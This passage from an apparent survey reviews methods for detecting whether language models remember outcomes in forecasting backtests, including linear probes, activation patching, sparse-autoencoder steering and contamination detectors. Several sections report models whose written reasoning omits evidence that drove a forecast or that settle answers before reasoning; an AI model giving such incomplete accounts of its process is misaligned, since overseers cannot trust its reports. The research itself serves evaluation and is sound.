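The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update processes each token separately. The resulting lists of numbers are the model's *activations*, which change with each prompt while the weights stay the same. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

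A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads some property from an activation h. It calculates

p = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and p would be 0.69. To build a probe for recall, a researcher would collect activations labelled "recalled" and "not recalled" and adjust w and b until p matched the labels as closely as possible.

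Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier could learn to solve the task itself instead of detecting what the activations already contain. They also need to test a probe on data it was not trained on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question, so that no probe is tested on activations from a chain of reasoning used to train it.

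Even then, a high score can mislead. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) considers a forecasting model that receives some computer measurements taken every few seconds and others taken every few minutes. A probe might tell them apart because the model has learned about sampling rates, or just because the raw inputs look different. And a model that has learned the difference may not use it when forecasting.

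### A direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on questions that need reasoning with activations on questions that need memory. They took the activation at the last token of each question, just before the model answers, and calculated a *difference in means* at each layer:

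r = average activation on reasoning questions − average activation on memory questions.

This gives a direction, r, in the space of activations. A new question's score is its *projection*, which is how far its activation extends along r.

The reasoning questions included school mathematics problems from GSM8K and its multilingual version, MGSM. The memory questions included PopQA, a factual question set, and humanities questions from a Chinese benchmark. Hong and colleagues also used MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. GPT-4o rated each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and those rated above 0.5 counted as reasoning.

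The two groups separated clearly in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from all four families. On MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between a question's projection and GPT-4o's rating was 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

These labels describe types of question. GPT-4o rated the questions without knowing whether the tested model had seen them, so the correlation can't show whether the model remembered a given answer. A question about whether a recession will begin by the end of 2023 looks like a reasoning question even if the tested model remembers the outcome. A forecaster that legitimately draws on earlier recessions might also score towards the memory end.

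Hong and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects the answers, by steering the models:

new activation = activation + α × r.

They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for memory questions, and tuned the size of α on separate validation questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory part | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K |
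|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

The improvements are evidence that the direction does more than reflect the type of question, though some are very small. They also tested steering on 184 questions, picked because Llama 3 had answered them wrongly and their projections disagreed with GPT-4o's ratings. Accuracy rose from 0 to 21%, but this is weaker evidence because almost any change to the answers could improve a score of zero.

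The experiment most relevant to leakage used GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 templates from GSM8K and makes 50 versions of each with different numbers and other details. Steering the models away from reasoning lowered scores on these new versions more than on the originals, and very mild steering slightly raised scores on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly answering from memory. That would explain the pattern, but it could also arise if the new versions were harder and therefore easier to disrupt. The experiment has no record of which problems each model had seen.

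Hong and colleagues define memorisation as a model doing worse when a question is altered. They acknowledge that the same direction may not capture counterfactual memorisation, which is the difference in a model's behaviour when it is trained with and without a given text. Temporal leakage involves counterfactual memorisation.

### RADAR and the word "if"

*RADAR* (Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector meant to tell whether a model recalled an answer or reasoned its way to it. The detector calculates 37 features, such as how early in the layers the model becomes confident and how narrowly it focuses its attention. Four standard classifiers then vote. The detector classified 93 of 100 test prompts correctly.

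The classifiers had only 30 training examples, 15 of each kind, and all the activations came from DialoGPT-medium, a small conversational model. Accuracy was 100% on the easy prompts and the "complex reasoning" prompts, but 76.7% (23 of 30) on the prompts Kattamuri and colleagues considered challenging. With so few of these, the true accuracy on them could plausibly be between about 59% and 88%.

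This result looks worse when broken down by label. The reported accuracies, 97.7% on recall and 89.3% on reasoning, correspond to 43 of 44 recall prompts and 50 of 56 reasoning prompts correctly classified. If the labels match the names of the groups, only six of the 30 challenging prompts were labeled "reasoning", and RADAR got all six wrong. It classified 29 of the 30 as recall. Classifying all 30 as recall would have scored 80%.

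The labels also follow the wording. "The capital of France is" is labelled recall, while "If X is the capital of France, then X is" is labelled reasoning, although both need the same fact. A rule that calls a prompt "reasoning" whenever it starts with "If" would correctly label seven of the eight examples that Kattamuri and colleagues print. The exception is "What is the sum of 10 and 15?", which is labelled reasoning even though "2 + 2 equals" is labelled recall. RADAR may therefore have learned to recognise sentence forms, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether it would recognise a remembered election result.

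### LogitTrace and early answers

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that a model has seen a mathematics problem before. It applies the model's final step, which turns activations into next-token probabilities, after every layer instead of only the last. This roughly shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. If the answer is 42, for example, the method can track the probability of the digit 4 from layer to layer. A small neural network then classifies the sequence of probabilities as contaminated or clean. The idea is that a model settles on an answer in earlier layers when it has memorised it.

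LogitTrace flagged 95.6% of the contaminated problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.6% of the clean ones. When the problems were reworded, it flagged 63.1% of the contaminated ones and 2.2% of the clean ones. When they were translated into French, it flagged only 20.0% of the contaminated ones.

The contaminated problems came from older benchmarks, and each model could complete their text word for word. The clean ones came from other benchmarks, which the paper describes as newer than the models. The two sets therefore differ in source and date as well as exposure. Difficulty could matter too, since a model may also settle early on an easy answer. The detector flagged 94.9% of mathematics questions from MMLU, and the tested model's accuracy was 33 points higher on those than on the rest. Contamination could explain this, but a detector of easy questions would give the same result.

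A second experiment avoids most of these weaknesses. The researchers kept the detector fixed and fine-tuned a model on problems that the detector had mostly classified as clean. The share the detector flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1% in the version with the most adjustable weights. The problems were the same before and after, so their source, date and wording can't explain the rise. General effects of fine-tuning could explain some of it, and fine-tuning a model on different problems would help measure those effects. The detector still missed more than half of the problems after the model had trained on them 32 times, which is far more repetition than most outcomes get in ordinary training text.

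### DICE and labels from known exposure

In *DICE*, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) controlled exposure by fine-tuning one copy of Llama-2 7B on general instructions and others on the same kind of instructions plus GSM8K test problems or paraphrases of them. They gave the same problems to the contaminated and clean copies, found the layer where the activations differed most, and trained a small neural network to tell the copies apart.

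This kind of label is stronger because it records what happened in training. With RADAR, a classifier can succeed using only the wording of the prompt. DICE has the same prompts in both classes, so any difference in the activations must come from the training histories.

DICE separated the copies almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99 on all four sets of GSM8K-style problems. For a copy trained on the original problems, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.92 on those problems but only 0.15 on paraphrases.

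However, the label describes the model, not the individual question. Tu and colleagues trained one copy on half of the GSM8K test problems, and DICE flagged it just as reliably on the other half, which that copy had not seen in fine-tuning. They intended this, because they wanted DICE to detect training on similar problems. In a backtest, such a flag would be a false alarm, since a model that has read about one election doesn't necessarily know the result of another.

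An evaluator could fix this by having each copy learn the outcomes of different questions, with one copy learning those of questions 1 to 500 and the other those of questions 501 to 1,000. A probe trained on both copies could not then get the labels right from the copy or the question alone. It would need a signal that depends on whether that copy had learned that question's outcome.

### When a model learned something

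Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested whether a model's activations reveal when it learned about something. They took facts about 16,000 historical figures and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about them. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, with different figures in each.

Afterwards, they asked the model a new kind of question about each figure, such as what the string means, and trained probes on the activations. When tested on figures that the model had learned about but the probes had not seen, the probes could distinguish first-stage figures from last-stage ones with about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart. The average activations for the six stages also lined up in the order of training.

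Several checks suggest that this signal reflects when the model learned the facts. The names were random, so they gave no clue to the stage. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers trained the model on all the figures mixed together from the start, or used a model with no fine-tuning. When they trained a model again on the figures from one earlier stage, the average for that stage moved to the "most recent" end. Matching the two groups on measures of the model's confidence removed little of the signal at most positions in the prompt.

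The signal doesn't depend only on when the model saw the data, though. Training for 15 passes instead of five also moved a stage towards the recent end, so data the model saw many times can look like data it saw recently. After 30 more passes through all the figures mixed together, the probes' accuracy fell to about 63%.

The order of training also differs from the order in which events happened. Developers usually shuffle the main body of training text, so a model may be trained on a 2023 history of the financial crisis before a housing report from 2007. The same event also appears many times in training. If the examples used in the last stage of training mention the 2008 crisis, it could look recently learned. The two orders match more closely in models trained on text in date order, such as the one by Kelly and colleagues. Even there, a tenth-anniversary article would put the 2008 crisis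 into the text for 2018.

Evaluators also need to know whether the model learned one particular outcome, which is harder to detect than when a name appeared in training. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every figure in both training stages but used different questions about that figure in each. Probes identified the stage of a particular training question only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. Most backtests resemble this harder case. For example, a model has been trained on years of text about Apple, and the evaluator wants to know whether it also learned Apple's share price for one month.

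### What a valid probe would need

A probe for temporal leakage needs labels that show which outcomes the model saw in training. Researchers can get these labels by planting documents in the training data, as Wei and colleagues did with the Hubble models, or by searching public training data. They can also fine-tune two copies of a model, one with the outcomes and one without, but this gives clear labels only for the exposure that fine-tuning added. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that the original model may already have seen the material. For forecasts, the added outcomes should therefore come from after the original model's cutoff or be invented.

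The exposed and unexposed questions also have to match in topic and period. Otherwise a probe might only detect the period, as Min-K% often did. Under the test in *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), if the model had seen neither group, someone reading only the text should do no better than chance at telling the groups apart. Only assigning the questions to the two groups at random guarantees this.

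Dividing the items by date can make a probe look much better than it is. Braun discusses an earlier probe by Liu and colleagues, which had an AUC of 0.70 on Wikipedia articles divided by date. Other researchers had deliberately contaminated models with some items from a dataset and left out others. On those models, the probe's AUC was 0.54 for items included once and 0.52 for items included twice.

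Testing a probe on held-out events guards against it merely learning particular texts. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found that a probe could perfectly separate a single memorised passage, such as the opening of a software licence, from a paraphrase using the wording alone. They therefore trained probes on several such pairs and tested them on a passage left out of training. They also measured how accurately probes could separate two paraphrases that the model had not memorised, and subtracted that accuracy as a baseline.

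In a version of this test on Pythia-70M, a very small model, the remaining gap averaged 32 percentage points, but it was still 19 points in a copy with random weights, which can't have memorised anything. More than half of the apparent signal therefore didn't require memory, so an untrained copy is a useful extra control. In forecasting, the evaluator would need to hold out whole events, because if the probe's training and test sets both included questions about the same election, the probe could succeed by recognising the election.

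A text-only baseline measures how much a classifier can learn from the prompt without the model. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this comparison for a probe that predicts reasoning errors:

advantage = AUC of the probe − AUC of the text classifier.

If a leakage probe had an AUC of 0.80 and a classifier given only the words had one of 0.76, the activations would have added just 0.04. Braun recommends taking activations before the correct answer appears in the text, because later ones can reflect how well the answer fits. A probe that used those later activations could pick out easy questions instead of remembered ones.

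The last requirement is to test the probe on planted outcomes, to check that it detects knowledge of the outcome rather than familiarity with the subject. The probe should score high after a model reads that a company won a contract, but not after the model reads the same article with the result removed. Braun's carefully controlled probe failed a similar test, giving no reliable signal on deliberately contaminated models. One result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in one of the corrections. These tests used benchmark questions rather than forecasts, and Braun leaves open whether models have a general signal of familiarity.

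No published study appears to meet all of these conditions for forecasts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues controlled exposure and tested on held-out figures, but didn't plant outcomes for a model to forecast. In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) looked for internal signs of hindsight in forecasts, but inferred hindsight from the models' answers rather than from known exposure.

Zhang and Stadie's twin models could supply most of what is missing. A researcher could train a probe on the leaked twin to separate questions with planted documents from questions without any. Random assignment would keep topic and period from confounding the comparison. The probe might still detect only that the leaked twin had been trained on documents about the subject. To check, the researcher could run the probe on the clean twin, which was trained on the same documents without the outcomes. If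 the probe flagged the same questions there, it would be detecting familiarity with the subject.

The experiment would work only if the signal were fairly strong. The 988 questions were split among five copy counts, so each count would have about 200 questions if the groups were equal. A probe separating 200 questions with 64 copies from 200 with none would need an AUC of about 0.56 to be distinguishable from guessing at the usual 5% level. Signals as weak as those from Liu and colleagues' probe (AUCs of 0.54 and 0.52) would probably go undetected. Questions that share an event would raise the required AUC further.

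## Do changes inside the model show what drove a forecast?

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about an outcome, but the model may not have used that information in its forecast. Suppose a model in a backtest puts the chance of a recession at 60%, while a probe of its activations indicates that no recession happened. The 60% could still be based entirely on the interest rates in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

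A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but changing them no longer affected the answer. To find out what a model uses, researchers therefore have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

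### Swapping activations between two prompts

The standard method is *activation patching*. As *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes it, researchers run the model on a prompt it answers correctly and on a damaged version it gets wrong, then copy one activation from the correct run into the incorrect one. If this restores the right answer, that activation carries something the right answer depends on.

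In a forecasting test, the two prompts could be versions of the same question with a real date and a fake date, as in Eliseev and Seleznev's tests. Suppose the model puts the chance of a recession at 90% with the real date and 40% with the fake one, and patching one activation from the real-date run into the fake-date run raises the 40% to 80%. That activation accounts for (80 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 80%, of the difference. But it could be carrying a memory of the recession or legitimate knowledge of the economy before the as-of date. Patching can't separate these two possibilities unless the prompts differ only in whether they trigger the memory, which is hard to arrange.

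Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models a false claim, such as that grass is purple, and varied how reliable it sounded. The models followed the prompt more often when it said "definitely purple" than when it called the claim "an unverified rumor". Like Hong and colleagues, they used a difference in means to find a direction, here from doubtful to reliable-sounding claims.

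Steering along this direction worked well. Qwen2.5-7B followed the doubtful claims 14% of the time, and 76% of the time after the researchers added four times the average difference. A push that strong may take the activations well outside their normal range, so it doesn't show that the direction matters when nobody interferes. Shih and colleagues therefore also swapped values between real runs:

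new activation = activation + (z_other − z_own) × s,

where s is the direction, scaled to length 1, and z is how far each activation extends along it. Everything else in the activation stays the same.

Repeating the swap at eight layers had a combined effect equal to 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. These percentages add the effects of swapping each way, so a direction that carried the whole difference would score 200%. The average swap closed about a third of the gap in Qwen and about 15% in OLMo. Swapping random directions had almost no effect, so the result is real, but most of the difference must come from something other than this direction.

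In another test, directions learned from questions about states separated reliable-sounding from doubtful claims about countries, and vice versa, with an AUC of at least 0.995. Yet changing them at any single layer shifted the models' choices by less than 4 points, while changing the wording shifted them by 45 to 49. A near-perfect probe score is therefore a poor guide to what changing a direction will do. The model may still use the direction, since single-layer swaps were also weaker in the colour test.

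### Recall, rules of thumb and guesses

Patching results are also easy to misread when the sample mixes answers produced in different ways. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) made this point in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, using a method called PRISM. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" by recalling her birthplace or by relying on her Swedish-sounding name. Earlier studies counted both as recall if the answer was right.

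PRISM sorts such answers using a few checks. An answer that changes when the question is reworded counts as a guess. A stable answer about an invented person must come from a rule of thumb, since the model can't have memorised it. A stable, correct answer about a well-known subject, with no clue in the wording, counts as exact recall.

Saynova and colleagues then used *causal tracing*, a form of patching. They scrambled the subject's name, restored one activation at a time and measured how much of the answer's lost probability returned. For exact recall, what mattered most was the feed-forward updates in the middle layers at the last token of the name. For guesses, the late layers at the end of the prompt were decisive. For rules of thumb, no single place was decisive.

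When the researchers mixed the three kinds in equal parts, the average looked like exact recall, although the other two kinds made up 67% of the sample. Backtests also mix kinds of answers, since a model may remember one election result and assume that the incumbent won another. An evaluator who averages over the correct forecasts could find the pattern for recall even if most of them didn't depend on recall.

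A small classifier sorted the traces into four kinds (the fourth was ordinary text with no fact to complete) with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The recall examples used well-known subjects and the rule-of-thumb examples used invented names, so the classifier may have relied partly on whether a name was familiar. That cue would not reveal leakage in a forecast of Apple's share price, because the name is familiar whether or not the model can recall the price.

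Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, claim that early and middle layers handle recall and later ones handle reasoning. The evidence is too weak to build a leakage test on. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments used one model and 60 questions. Disabling the supposed recall components lowered recall by 15%, or about five answers out of 30. The paper's list of specialised layers also contradicts the claim, since two of the three reasoning layers are layers 1 and 2, while the recall layers run as late as layer 25.

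### Splitting activations into features

A single direction can combine several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, called a *feature*, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

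The features a probe relies on need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked the 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B by how closely they matched a truthfulness probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true/false answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Removing 16 features that were high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The contrast was smaller when the researchers repeated the test with different samples (10.5% against 5.9%). Nearly all the flips went from "true" to "false" (86 of 90 in one set), and the model didn't become more accurate. In a backtest where most questions resolved "yes", a similar one-way shift could look like less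 leakage even if it had nothing to do with memory.

### Steering a model towards the as-of date

Merchant and Levy used sparse autoencoders to look for features connected with hindsight. They split a model's written reasoning into segments of about 256 tokens. A second language model marked the passages where the first one forecast from information available at the time, commented on the limits of its own knowledge, or used later events. Merchant and Levy then identified candidate features from the activations in those passages.

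Another way to label the answers is to look at questions where the prediction market's favourite lost. If the model picked the actual winner, hindsight is a likely explanation, whereas a model that picked the favourite probably wasn't using hindsight. Neither label is certain, because a good forecaster sometimes beats the market and a model can remember an outcome without acting on it.

To steer the model, the researchers clamp a feature, which means holding its strength at a chosen value c:

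new activation = activation + (c − f) × d.

If the feature's strength is normally 3 and c is 18, this adds 15 times the feature's direction. Setting c to zero removes the feature.

Merchant and Levy tested the features on forecasts of company acquisitions, a different kind of forecast from the market questions used to find the features. Amplifying the time-awareness features substantially reduced lookahead bias and preserved general reasoning performance. Steering the supposed lookahead features had no effect, and steering also failed on the original market questions.

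This asymmetry matters because the experiment changed the model's behaviour without locating the memory behind it. The supposed lookahead features may only indicate that hindsight is present, or the memory may be spread over many other features. Amplifying time-awareness may work like a stronger instruction to respect the date, and a model can follow such an instruction while retaining its memory of the outcome.

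Two of the examples suggest that this happened. In one, the model was asked to forecast from January 1, 2018 which companies the mining firm Newmont might buy within two years. Without steering, its reasoning mentioned that the Goldcorp deal closed in 2019, and it put Goldcorp first. With the feature clamped at 18, its reasoning included a warning against hindsight, and it named Kinross, Agnico Eagle and Newcrest instead. But the same reasoning also mentioned that Newmont had bought Newcrest in 2023. Newcrest was on the unsteered list too, so its presence on the steered list proves little, but the mention of the 2023 purchase shows that the model still had access to later events.

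Goldcorp's disappearance isn't clearly an improvement either, since some mergers are predictable. A model that avoids an answer because its training data showed the answer to be correct is still using hindsight.

The other example was a question about Johnson & Johnson as of July 2019. Steering removed Momenta, the drug company that Johnson & Johnson actually bought, but the steered reasoning mentioned AstraZeneca's purchase of Alexion, which happened after July 2019, and then put Alexion first. It also listed Celgene as available because it wrongly dated the announcement of Bristol Myers Squibb's takeover to September 2019. The takeover was announced in January 2019, so any analyst in July would have known about it.

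Pushing the feature too far also damaged the writing. Chinese characters appeared inside English words, and some answers degenerated into repetition. The standard ability scores did not reflect this, so evaluators need to read the steered answers as well as score them.

### Removing evidence and watching the forecast

Evaluators can also change the evidence in the prompt instead of the activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting that reads a few news articles before it answers. They removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast and written reasoning with the originals.

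Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt. So the reasoning often did not show that an article had mattered.

Some of the 107 cases may be noise, though. Each forecast was the average of three runs. If the stated probability typically varies by 10 points between runs, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 8 points, and many shifts above 5 would happen by chance.

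The model acknowledged planted evidence much more often. When the researchers added a misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model accepted and cited the article in 81% of cases, and accepted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%.

Sarfati and colleagues had also trained a probe to predict whether the model's final answer would be right. Across both experiments, the probe's output and the forecast moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same.

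Calling the probe a "lie detector" goes too far. It was trained on activations from the model's reasoning, so it may track only how confident the model is in a given run. If so, it would respond to a random shift in confidence as readily as to one caused by a missing article. It also can't distinguish confidence based on evidence from confidence based on memory, since both can make an answer more likely to be right.

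### Answers that come before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much the written reasoning contributes to a forecast. They gave a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, an empty reasoning section and made it answer immediately. On 67% of the questions in the main test set, this forced answer matched the answer the model gave most often after reasoning. On two sets of questions based on Al Jazeera's reporting, it matched on 64% and 56%. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main set and by less on the others. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time.

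The forecast is therefore largely fixed before the model writes any reasoning, though a third or more of the answers still changed. This makes the written reasoning weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. The clean-looking explanations in Li and colleagues' study also suggest this.

It would be a mistake to conclude that an early answer is a remembered one. The model has already processed the whole prompt before it writes its first word, and it can weigh the evidence during that processing. The smaller model was right on 86–94% of the questions where an article mentioned the correct answer, and on only about 30% of the rest. So its answers depended heavily on what it had just read. (Accuracy that high also suggests that some of the articles had all but settled the question, which would be leakage through search rather than memory.)

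The Al Jazeera questions are more direct evidence of this. The set with 56% agreement comes from the first quarter of 2026. The smaller model was built on Qwen3, which came out in 2025. If the larger model was too, its original training text can't have contained those outcomes. The larger model still settled on most of its answers before reasoning.

### Cutting off the reasoning to expose memory

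When a problem normally has to be solved in steps, a model that gives the correct answer immediately may be recalling it. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, use this to detect contamination in mathematics. They force a model to give its final answer with no working, first on the original problems and then on copies with different numbers. Some models can do a lot of arithmetic without writing it down, but that should help equally with both sets, so a model that does better on the originals has probably memorised them.

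They tested two models on problems from MATH, a benchmark whose training problems both developers had used, and on GSM1K, which came out after both models' cutoffs. The table gives the percentage of forced answers that were right.

| Model and problems | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
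| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0 | not tested | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3 | not tested | 22.2 |

Memory still helped the models when problems were reworded but not when the numbers changed, and there was no clear gap on the unseen problems. With full reasoning, the models did about equally well on the original and altered problems, so the altered ones weren't simply harder. In another experiment, Lan and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of half of a benchmark. The method flagged that half and found little evidence that the models had trained on the other half. It was more precise than DICE, which also flagged problems the model hadn't trained on.

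Lan and colleagues convert the p-value for the gap into a "contamination confidence". For p below about 0.37,

B = 1/(−e × p × ln p) and confidence = B/(B + 1).

A p-value of 0.01 gives B = 8.0 and a confidence of 0.89. B is the strongest evidence that such a p-value could represent, and the formula assumes even odds beforehand, so this confidence doesn't mean an 89% chance of contamination.

The method is hard to apply to forecasting. Nobody can change the candidates in the 2020 election and look up who would have won, so there is no altered copy with a known answer. Questions from after the cutoff could serve as the comparison, but they bring back the problems of recency and difficulty. Forecasts also don't need written steps the way hard mathematics does, so a correct immediate answer is much less suspicious.

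Zhang and Stadie's twin models would make up for the missing copies, because both twins can answer the same questions and only one has seen the outcomes. An evaluator could have both answer immediately and then again after reasoning. If the leaked twin's advantage were larger without reasoning, reasoning would be masking memory in forecasts as it does in mathematics. If the advantage stayed the same, cutting off the reasoning would save computing time but would not make recall easier to detect.
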